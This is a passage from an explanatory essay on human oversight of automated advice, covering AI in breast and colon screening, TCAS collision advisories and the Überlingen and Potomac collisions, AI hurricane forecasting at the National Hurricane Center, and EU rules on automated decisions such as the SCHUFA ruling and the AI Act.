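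These figures are invented, and the combined result would be lower in practice because of automation bias and because faint tumours are hard for both the human and the AI to see. But the example shows how the same clinic could have both good results like MASAI's and a decline like the one reported in Poland.

### How a clinic could detect the decline

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it off. This is feasible for colonoscopy. A centre would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one. It could therefore judge its doctors as a group but not individually, since the Polish doctors averaged about 40 examinations each per period.

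In breast screening, cancer is too rare for this to work well. Detecting a fall from 5 to 4 cancers found per 1,000 women would take about 70,000 unaided screenings in each period. If AI helps as much as it did in the MASAI trial, screening 70,000 women without it would miss about 100 cancers that AI-supported screening would have found.

A test set is much faster. Once a year, radiologists could read old mammograms with known outcomes without AI, including cancers that the software had scored as low risk. They could then read others with AI scores, some of them deliberately wrong, as in Dratsch's experiment. People read differently when they know they are being tested and that many of the images contain cancer, so their results would not match their daily performance. A decline from one year to the next would still be a warning if the sets were equally difficult.

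Clinics could also learn from routine work if the software recorded the radiologist's opinion before showing its own result. PRAIM's safety net already does something similar. It triggered for 3,959 mammograms in the AI group but showed an alert for only 2,233, because radiologists had already marked the rest as suspicious. A programme could track the share of confirmed cancers that radiologists marked before any alert. If that share fell, they would be relying more on the AI.

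This record would not cover cancers that the software misses. To count those, a programme could re-examine the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers and record how many had a visible tumour and a low score. The results would take about two years.

These measures all work best if they start before a clinic introduces AI. A clinic that already uses AI can still follow the trend, but it can't tell how much its doctors' unaided detection changed in the first three months, when the Polish drop appeared.

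## Collision warnings that pilots must obey

When an airline pilot hears "climb, climb" from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), another aircraft may be half a minute away. The pilot must climb, even if an air traffic controller has just ordered a descent, and has less time to check the warning than a radiologist has to look at a mammogram again. TCAS uses fixed rules, not machine learning. The United States has required it on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993, and Europe since 2000.

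### From radio signals to "climb"

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing. Every second, the computer estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are at their closest. In its simplest form, the estimate is

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

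Two aircraft that are 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have 36 seconds before they meet. These figures come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident bureau, BFU, on a collision at Überlingen.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the closest approach if the aircraft are also likely to pass too close in height. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre yet. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, usually to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS selects the manoeuvre, and the pilot has five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start flying it.

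If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other gets one to descend. The advisories are only vertical, and TCAS measures bearing too imprecisely to work out which way the other aircraft is heading. It can strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory as the situation changes.

### A near miss over Japan

Coordination can fail if only one crew follows the advice. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan meant to order a DC-10 to descend but gave the order to a Boeing 747 by mistake. The two Japan Airlines aircraft were carrying 677 people. TCAS then advised the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller's order instead, so both aircraft descended. They passed about 135 metres apart after the 747's captain saw the DC-10 and dived to avoid it. About 100 people on the 747 were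 hurt.

Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002. Less than two weeks earlier, 71 people had died in Germany after the same kind of conflict between a controller's instructions and those from TCAS.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Italy to Brussels. A Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers and nine crew was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet and under the control of Zurich, where one controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines, and a delayed Airbus was taking up most of the controller's attention. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone.

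| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller orders a descent |
| 36 | Advisory to descend; the pilot complies | Advisory to climb; the crew starts to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the order |
| 22 | Advisory to increase descent; the pilot complies | |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it | |
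| 8 | | Advisory to increase climb; the descent continues |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The controller repeated the order to descend and warned of traffic on the right, although the Boeing was on the left. He then considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus.

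The BFU could not establish why the instructor followed the controller's order instead of the TCAS advisory. The instructor may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, doubted that its advisories took precedence over a controller's orders, or not realised that the Boeing would get the opposite advisory. The crew had passed a TCAS course but had never practised with the system in a simulator.

TCAS could in principle have reversed its advisories once the Tupolev was going the wrong way, but the software allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This condition was meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate with less than 100 feet between them, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. A later version, TCAS 7.1, has improved reversal logic.

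### How the advice became binding

The rules in 2002 did not settle whether a crew should follow the controller or TCAS when their instructions conflicted. Procedures from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual said that controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout were the most important protection against collisions, but another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The TCAS maker's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first.

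BFU argued that pilots should have no such freedom, because a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". In October 2002 it asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller said. ICAO changed its procedures in late 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, says that pilots who learned TCAS in the United States had always given it priority over the controller.

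Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. But the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their advisory, partly because the radio channel was busy, and another message drowned out part of the report. BFU therefore also asked ICAO to start developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically.

### What pilots do with the advisories

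Pilots do not always obey collision warnings, even when the rules require them to. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported radar data from the Boston area on how pilots responded to advisories to climb. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63% went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and 24% went the opposite way.

Many of those pilots could probably see the other aircraft and thought the advisory unnecessary. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that TCAS often issues advisories when pilots are keeping their distance by sight, because its logic does not allow for the smaller gaps that are normal in that situation. Aircraft that climb or descend quickly before levelling off a safe 1,000 feet away can also trigger them. The Boston figures are old and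 come from one busy area, so they may not represent airline flying in general.

Conflicts with controllers also continued after the rule change. In 2013 Swiss investigators reported on an incident in which one crew first followed the advisory, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

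Needless advisories give pilots a reason to disobey the necessary ones. One aim of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, is to issue fewer of them. Its designers treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The model has four parts:

- A state describes the situation, including the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time left and any advisory already in force.
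- The actions are the possible advisories, including none.
- Transition probabilities describe how each action is likely to change the state over the next second, given that pilots respond late and the other aircraft may turn or level off.
- Costs are penalties, with a very large one for a collision and small ones for alerts and for changes of advice.

The lowest expected cost from a state s is

J(s) = minimum over actions a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

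where s′ is a possible next state and P is its probability. A computer starts at the closest approach, where the costs are known, and works backwards one second at a time. The designers store the results in a large table before the system ever flies. In the air, the software estimates the current state, allows for errors in its sensors and looks up the action with the lowest expected cost.

The computer derives the table from a model that people wrote, not from examples of good advice, and the system does not keep learning in flight. The NTSB's description of these methods as based on machine learning is therefore only loosely true.

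In an invented example, 10,000 pairs of aircraft are approaching each other. If the system alerts them all immediately, one pair still collides. If it waits ten seconds, 90% of the pairs turn out to need no alert. It alerts the other 1,000, but because the alert is later, two pairs collide. Which option does less harm overall depends on how many needless alerts are as bad as one collision.

| | Alerts | Collisions | Cost if a collision counts as 1,000 alerts | Cost if it counts as 10,000 alerts |
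|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 10,000 | 1 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| Wait ten seconds | 1,000 | 2 | 3,000 | 21,000 |

The system waits in the first case and alerts at once in the second. Waiting avoids 9,000 alerts but adds one collision, so the choice changes when one collision is counted as equal to 9,000 alerts. Designers and regulators have to choose how many alerts to accept to prevent one collision, because calculation can't determine the right number. The example leaves out alarm fatigue, which could make waiting safer than alerting at once.

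A good model can improve on both counts. NTSB cites US simulation studies in which ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. Engineers completed the standard in 2018, but no aircraft had the system in service when NTSB reported in January 2026. Europe accepted the standard only in March 2025, and nobody is required to replace TCAS.

### Checking a neural network

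ACAS Xu, a version for drones, became a well-known test case in AI research. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks took up less than three megabytes. But tests can't cover every possible combination of speeds and angles, so a network might give bad advice in a situation that nobody had tested.

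In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that can prove a statement about a neural network's output for every input in a given range. For example, it can check whether a network ever advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved some of the properties they tried and found a counterexample to another. Some checks ran out of time.

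Faster programs followed, including Katz's own Marabou in 2019, and the networks became a standard benchmark in an annual competition for these programs. Other researchers combined the networks with models of how aircraft move, because a network can give acceptable advice at each moment and still lead an aircraft into danger over the course of a minute. These proofs also depend on the model of the aircraft and on what the researchers chose to check. None of them would have prevented the collision at Überlingen, because the software there worked as designed.

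### Over the Potomac, below the limit

TCAS does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Below 400 feet in a descent, it also stops announcing "traffic, traffic."

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Washington's Reagan airport when an Army Black Hawk helicopter crossed its path. They collided over the Potomac River at 278 feet, and all 67 people aboard died. The NTSB found that the jet's TCAS had worked as designed. TCAS gave a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for it to issue an advisory to climb. The spoken warning did not include the helicopter's position, and the crew was busy turning towards a short runway. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

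The main causes included the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) placement of a helicopter route close to the approach path and controllers' reliance on pilots to keep apart by sight. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the jet in sight but had apparently not identified it correctly. The NTSB lists the limits of both aircraft's warning systems as a contributing factor. The helicopter had no built-in collision warning. Its crew carried tablets that could have given an alert 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots did not usually watch them on these low routes, and their helmets could not play the sound.

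The low-altitude limits exist to prevent needless alerts. When engineers set them, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger advisories in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but the limits have not changed. Pilots may not know the limits. When investigators asked five pilots from the jet's airline, only one knew the height at which resolution advisories stop. A pilot who does not know this height could take the lack of an order to climb as a sign that the danger is not serious.

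Researchers at Lincoln Laboratory simulated the same encounter with different equipment, varying the errors in the tracking data. They counted near collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Change | Fall in the risk of a near collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
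| ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, on the Black Hawk; the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory after five seconds, which real pilots often fail to do. The simulations covered only this encounter, so they do not measure how many needless climbs a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches. Each needless climb would break off a landing close to the ground, so a false alarm is worse there than at cruising height.

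There is still a good case for lowering the limit. In a flight simulator, one crew had to look for traffic after the warning, drifted too high and abandoned the approach. A busy crew can follow an order to climb more easily than they can respond to "traffic, traffic", because they don't have to find the other aircraft first.

The NTSB's 50 recommendations also include upgrading existing TCAS units with symbols that show which way other traffic is heading, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the pilots' union ALPA. The slides from the NTSB's final meeting, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), proposed two recommendations on the helicopter version, one to the FAA and one to RTCA, which develops the technical standards.

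### Why obedience is reasonable here

A rough calculation from the recorded heights and standard climb and descent rates suggests that the common view of the Überlingen collision, that TCAS was right and the controller wrong, is slightly inaccurate.

| Boeing | Tupolev | Approximate vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Descends as TCAS advises | Climbs as TCAS advises | 1,400 feet |
| Descends as TCAS advises | Stays level | 700 feet |
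| Stays level | Descends as the controller orders | 1,100 feet |
| Stays level | Stays level | 50 feet |
| Descends as TCAS advises | Descends as the controller orders | None |

Either source of advice would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different ones. The first reason for a binding rule is that it lets each crew predict what the other will do, which matters more than whether a particular advisory is the best possible. A pilot who overrides an advisory for good reasons can still cause a collision, because the pilot doesn't know what the other crew will do.

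Putting the controller first would work less well, because a controller has to speak to one crew at a time and may not know that an advisory exists. TCAS issues both advisories almost simultaneously and updates its estimate every second. In the 36 seconds available at Überlingen, nobody could have investigated the disagreement and agreed on a plan by radio.

The task is also narrow. TCAS chooses between up and down using a few measured quantities, whereas a sepsis model has to detect an illness that doctors find hard to define. Obeying a needless advisory at cruising height usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet and adds a minute of work. It can therefore be sensible for pilots to obey even if most advisories come in encounters that would not have ended in a collision.

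Long testing helps, but less than it might seem. By 2002, American airliners had carried TCAS for more than eight years, yet the rules were still unclear. Experience justifies requiring pilots to obey the warnings only if it covers the crews, controllers and manuals as well as the software.

The strongest objection to this rule is that a pilot who must obey can no longer catch the system's mistakes. If an aircraft transmits the wrong altitude, TCAS may direct the pilot the wrong way. It also cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. The rule partly addresses these problems by letting pilots refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and terrain warnings take priority over TCAS.

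A broader exception for pilots who can see the other aircraft is harder to defend, because at night, against city lights, a pilot can be looking at the wrong aircraft and have no way of telling. The Black Hawk's crew also believed they had the jet in sight. German and American guidance allowed such an exception in 2002, and it may be harmless in clear daylight with one other aircraft nearby.

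## AI forecasts at the US National Hurricane Center

A forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has about three hours to compare a dozen computer models and can reject any of them, whereas a pilot has five seconds to start obeying a collision warning. NHC began using AI models in its forecasts in late June 2025, according to the AFP article *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026). The most accurate of these is Google DeepMind's model, which the company described in *Nature* in August 2026. Over the past two seasons, it has predicted storms' paths better than NHC's official forecasts at most time ranges.

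### How the model predicts a storm

Older models start with the current state of the atmosphere and solve the physical equations that govern it, which takes a supercomputer. AI models also start with the current state, but predict what comes next from patterns in past weather. Most learn these patterns from "reanalyses", global datasets that combine decades of observations, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

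In training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state a short time later and adjusts itself to reduce the error. To forecast up to 15 days ahead, it predicts one step at a time, using each result as the starting point for the next. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model also learned from records of nearly 5,000 storms, so it predicts a storm's path and strength along with the weather around it.

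The model uses data with a resolution of 28 kilometres. Hurricane Melissa's eye was about 19 kilometres wide on 27 October 2025, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025), so it would have fitted inside a single grid square. Scientists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required much finer detail. Google DeepMind says it is an open question how the model can predict strength without that detail.

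One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a Google AI chip, so the model can make many slightly different forecasts of the same storm, called an ensemble. DeepMind's ensemble had 50 forecasts in 2025 and has 1,000 in 2026, which makes it more likely to include rare outcomes. If an outcome has a 1 in 200 chance, about 78% of 50-forecast ensembles would not include it, compared with fewer than 1% of 1,000-forecast ensembles.

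### From a dozen models to one forecast

NHC publishes a new forecast for each active storm every six hours. Work on the 12:00 Universal Time forecast, for example, ends at 15:00, but the main American physics model, GFS, does not finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore take the 06:00 run and shift it to match the storm's observed position at 12:00, as Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues explain in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (2026).

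Forecasters also use blends of several models. Some are plain averages, but one, called HCCA, weights models by their past performance and corrects their usual errors. NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its blends in 2026. A human forecaster decides the official forecast of a storm's path and strength, and publishes a discussion explaining why.

Blending works because errors partly cancel out. If two models have typical errors a and b, and the correlation between the errors is r, the typical error of their average is roughly

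½ × √(a² + b² + 2rab)

Averaging the forecasts of two equally good models cuts the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Hogsett says AI and physics models make different types of errors, so an AI model can improve a blend even if it is no better than the others.

Averaging a forecast with one from a much weaker model can make it less accurate. In 2025, DeepMind's three-day forecasts of Atlantic storm paths were off by an average of 67 nautical miles, and those of the US Global Forecast System (GFS) by 129. A plain average of the two would have been off by about 72, even if their errors were unrelated.

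### Errors by forecast day

The table shows the average errors for 2025 from the NHC report. Path errors are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), and strength errors are in knots of maximum wind speed. "Pacific" means the eastern North Pacific, and DeepMind's figures are for its ensemble average.

| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic path, official | 31 | 49 | 81 | 114 | 169 |
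| Atlantic path, DeepMind | 26 | 41 | 67 | 112 | 173 |
| Pacific path, official | 27 | 41 | 53 | 78 | 112 |
| Pacific path, DeepMind | 28 | 39 | 45 | 57 | 87 |
| Atlantic strength, official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic strength, DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Pacific strength, official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Pacific strength, DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

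From one to three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms with errors 15% to 18% smaller than NHC's. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" NHC on Atlantic paths up to three days ahead, which understates the difference. In the Pacific, the model's path errors were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength in the Atlantic, and NHC was better in the Pacific at every range.

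The samples are small. The five-day Atlantic figures come from 59 forecasts issued six hours apart, which adds up to about 15 days of storms, so one unusual storm could have changed the result.

Google DeepMind says its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The 2025 Atlantic path figures support this for the leading European physics model, which had a two-day error of 65 nautical miles. But NHC's official forecasts were already more accurate than that model. DeepMind's three-day path forecasts were about as accurate as official forecasts for 63 hours ahead, a gain of about nine hours over NHC.

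Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) gives combined figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Five days ahead, DeepMind's path errors were up to 30% smaller than NHC's. Its strength forecasts were as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA's were the most accurate. These figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the season's first formed on 7 October, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026).

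*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast Hurricane Isaias's landfall in Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly forecast it in the western Florida Panhandle from the start. NHC's blended forecast was more accurate on the storm's strength.

### When the advice beats the adviser's client

DeepMind's model had smaller path errors on average in 2025 than the official forecast, contrary to Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. Forecasters could see the model's output for most of the season, so copying it would have reduced their average path error.

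The forecasters could not have known this at the time, because it was the model's first season and picking the best of a dozen models is easy only in hindsight. That defence is weaker for 2026, when the same model led again.

Part of the gap is also deliberate, because NHC moves its track gradually. Models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and officials who have to order an evacuation need a steadier forecast. Suppose a model's track suddenly shifts 90 miles east, and the forecaster closes a third of the remaining gap every six hours. The official track will have moved a total of 30 miles after one update, 50 after two and 63 after three. If the shift was real, the official forecast is still 27 miles behind at that point. If the model swings back after six hours, the public has seen a change of 30 miles instead of 90.

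Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows why a forecast's steadiness matters as well as its average error. DeepMind's model had the smallest path errors overall, but its forecast track jumped around far more than NHC's. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who calculated Lowry's figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

### Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

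Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October. Its steering winds were weak, and the models' forecast tracks varied widely. On the afternoon of 23 October, the average DeepMind track jumped from the northeast to the southwest, but the National Hurricane Center (NHC) moved its own track only slightly. NHC noted in its public discussion that all 50 members of the ensemble showed a major hurricane. It forecast rapid strengthening to category 4, although Melissa's winds were only about 40 knots.

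That night the models fell into three groups, according to the National Hurricane Center:

- GFS and the newer American regional models showed Melissa passing east of Jamaica.
- The European, Canadian, British and DeepMind models, along with HCCA, showed it passing south of the island and turning north near or beyond the western end.
- Two older regional models and the other blends showed it crossing Jamaica.

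By the next morning, the National Hurricane Center explained, its official track was roughly a blend of HCCA and DeepMind's model, and it put Melissa near western Jamaica in four days. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, that position was off by only 11 nautical miles.

The forecaster's harder decision was how strong Melissa would get. Early on 25 October, the official forecast peaked at 135 knots, just below the 137-knot threshold for category 5. Later that morning, about 40 of the 50 DeepMind ensemble members reached category 5. The forecaster wrote, "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet", because the track was still uncertain, according to the National Hurricane Center (NHC). The delay was short and probably did little harm. NHC still gave almost three days' notice of a category 5 landfall. As Melissa approached, the National Weather Service said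 in a bulletin that a category 4 landfall would be about as destructive as a category 5, and told people in Jamaica to "seek shelter now".

Melissa struck western Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots, tying the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. The preliminary death toll is 45 in Jamaica and 93 across the Caribbean.

Reinhart, a senior NHC specialist, reports that DeepMind's model predicted Hurricane Melissa's path as well as the official forecast or slightly better. NHC's forecasts of the storm's strength had smaller errors than every model's up to four days ahead. One possible reason is that the scores use the average of the ensemble's 50 forecasts. If the storm strengthens at a different time in each forecast, the average at any given hour is weaker than the peak in most of them. A forecaster who looks at all 50 can see that most show the storm becoming extremely strong.

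Google DeepMind says its model helped NHC make a historic forecast. NHC's forecast discussions support that, since forecasters cited the ensemble repeatedly and used its track. But they waited before accepting its most extreme prediction and ignored an earlier shift in its track towards the northeast.

### Should forecasters follow it more closely?

The case for following DeepMind's model more closely is strongest for storm tracks. Its track forecasts have been more accurate than the official ones in two seasons, and a smaller error four or five days ahead could spare some places a needless evacuation and give others more time to prepare. Forecasters could start with the model's track and depart from it only for a stated reason. They would still need to smooth out jumps between its successive forecasts, which would lose some of the added accuracy.

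The main reason to keep human judgement is that average scores say little about rare, dangerous storms. NHC pays special attention to rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that official forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 detected more of these cases and had a higher index than every real-time model, including DeepMind's. These cases matter more than their number suggests because they give people the least time to prepare.

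AI models may also forecast poorly when a storm is unlike any in their training data. Physical equations still apply to a storm of record strength, but patterns from past storms may not. Melissa is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because it was one of the most intense Atlantic hurricanes on record and the ensemble still showed the danger. But it is only one storm, and nobody appears to have published an independent test on storms that differ sharply from the training data. Physics models can also fail badly on extreme storms, so a fair test would compare how often each kind of model fails.

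In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricanes' paths well, but its strength forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms because they were far too low. A forecaster who trusted the model on strength because its paths were good would have underestimated many hurricanes. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the strength error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms.

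Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that it is uncomfortable not to know why a model is right. A good record can still justify trust without an explanation. The explanation matters most when the model disagrees with other models, because a forecaster then has to decide whether its forecast reflects something real.

Brown's argument that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure is partly true. Such data help set the starting conditions for AI models too, but a forecaster can notice that the storm's centre has moved since the last run, or that its structure doesn't match the structure in the model.

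Human forecasters also make mistakes. In 2025, official forecasts overestimated how much the storm Jerry would strengthen, after models had done the same, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*. A forecaster who blends models will usually repeat any error the models share.

### Hours to decide and a public score

Oversight is easier here than in most of the other settings because forecasters have time to check the AI's forecast. Three hours is enough to compare models and consult a colleague, and the next forecast is only six hours away. When NHC held back from forecasting category 5 on 25 October, it could correct the decision the same day, whereas a lifeguard who ignores a real alarm may be unable to correct the mistake in time.

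Forecasters can notice a mistake more easily when they have several models, because they can see when one differs from the rest. This protection could weaken as AI becomes more common, because agreement between blended forecasts is less informative if most of them include DeepMind's model. AI models also depend on physics-based models, which helped produce their training data.

The public score may be the most useful of these safeguards. After each season, the National Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with storms' actual paths and strengths, and it publishes the errors of individual official forecasts going back to 1970. Each forecast can be checked within five days, and it doesn't affect the storm. Sepsis alerts are much harder to score because treatment changes the patient's outcome.

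NHC also adjusts for how difficult a season was. It compares its error with that of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's recent behaviour and records of past storms:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, NHC's official two-day forecasts of storm strength were off by an average of 13.7 knots, compared with 10.0 over the previous five years, and missed the government target of 10 knots. But the year's storms were difficult to forecast, and the baseline's error also rose, from 16.5 knots to 23.1. Measured against the baseline, the forecasters' skill rose slightly, from 39% to 41%.

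Three of the people who assess the model's accuracy, Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin, also helped to develop it and co-wrote Google DeepMind's *Nature* paper. This is less of a problem than it would be with private hospital records, because outsiders can check the official error figures against the published storm tracks.

The published averages still don't show whether forecasters' own changes help. NHC could pick out the forecasts where its track differed most from DeepMind's and report which was closer to the storm's actual path and what reason the forecaster gave. A few seasons of such results would show which reasons for overriding the model tend to be good.

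## When the law treats advice as a decision

The National Hurricane Center is responsible for its forecasts whether or not it follows an AI model. A company that sells scores or alerts has reason to want the same arrangement, because if its software only advises, the legal duties that come with a decision fall on whoever acts on the advice. Under both European and American law, this holds for some systems and not for others, but for quite different reasons.

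### SCHUFA and the refused loan

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method. It cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal the factors behind the score or their weights, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

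Her case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. With some exceptions, Article 22 bans decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People subject to such a decision can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the score itself was an automated decision.

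In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges held that "decision" is a broad enough term to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. Its effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

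The judges also wanted to close a gap. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Such scoring is now unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. That court already had doubts, because the German provision regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

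In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

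The weak point of the SCHUFA ruling is that it depends on how banks behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that banks refused low scorers almost automatically. The judges set no percentage, so it is unclear whether the score would still count as a decision if a bank's staff overrode one low score in five. The same score could be a decision at one bank and advice at another. Refusals alone are also imperfect evidence of the score's influence, since a bank might have turned down many of the same people without it.

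### Safety alerts under the SCHUFA test

Most safety alerts would probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Dispatchers in Copenhagen recognised almost as many cardiac arrests without the alert as with it, so they did not draw strongly on it. A pool alarm sends a lifeguard to check on a swimmer, and the lifeguard decides what to do. A route app advises the person its advice affects, who can ignore it.

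Sorting mammograms by risk score is a harder case. In the MASAI trial, software assigned most mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, without anyone approving each case. That looks like a decision based solely on automated processing. It is less clear that losing the second reading significantly affects a woman, especially as the trial found more cancers this way. If a court held that it did, a screening programme would need either the woman's explicit consent or a law authorising the sorting, and Article 22 sets tighter limits for health data.

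### Which advice counts as high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, before anyone has used it. A system can enter the high-risk class by two routes, and it must then meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

| Route | Example | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III | Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Usually the provider | 2 December 2027 |
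| A product that needs outside assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one | Much medical software | Usually an independent body | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

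Having a person make the final decision does not take a system out of Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. A provider can avoid the high-risk class only through Article 6(3), which exempts a system that does at least one of the following:

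- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
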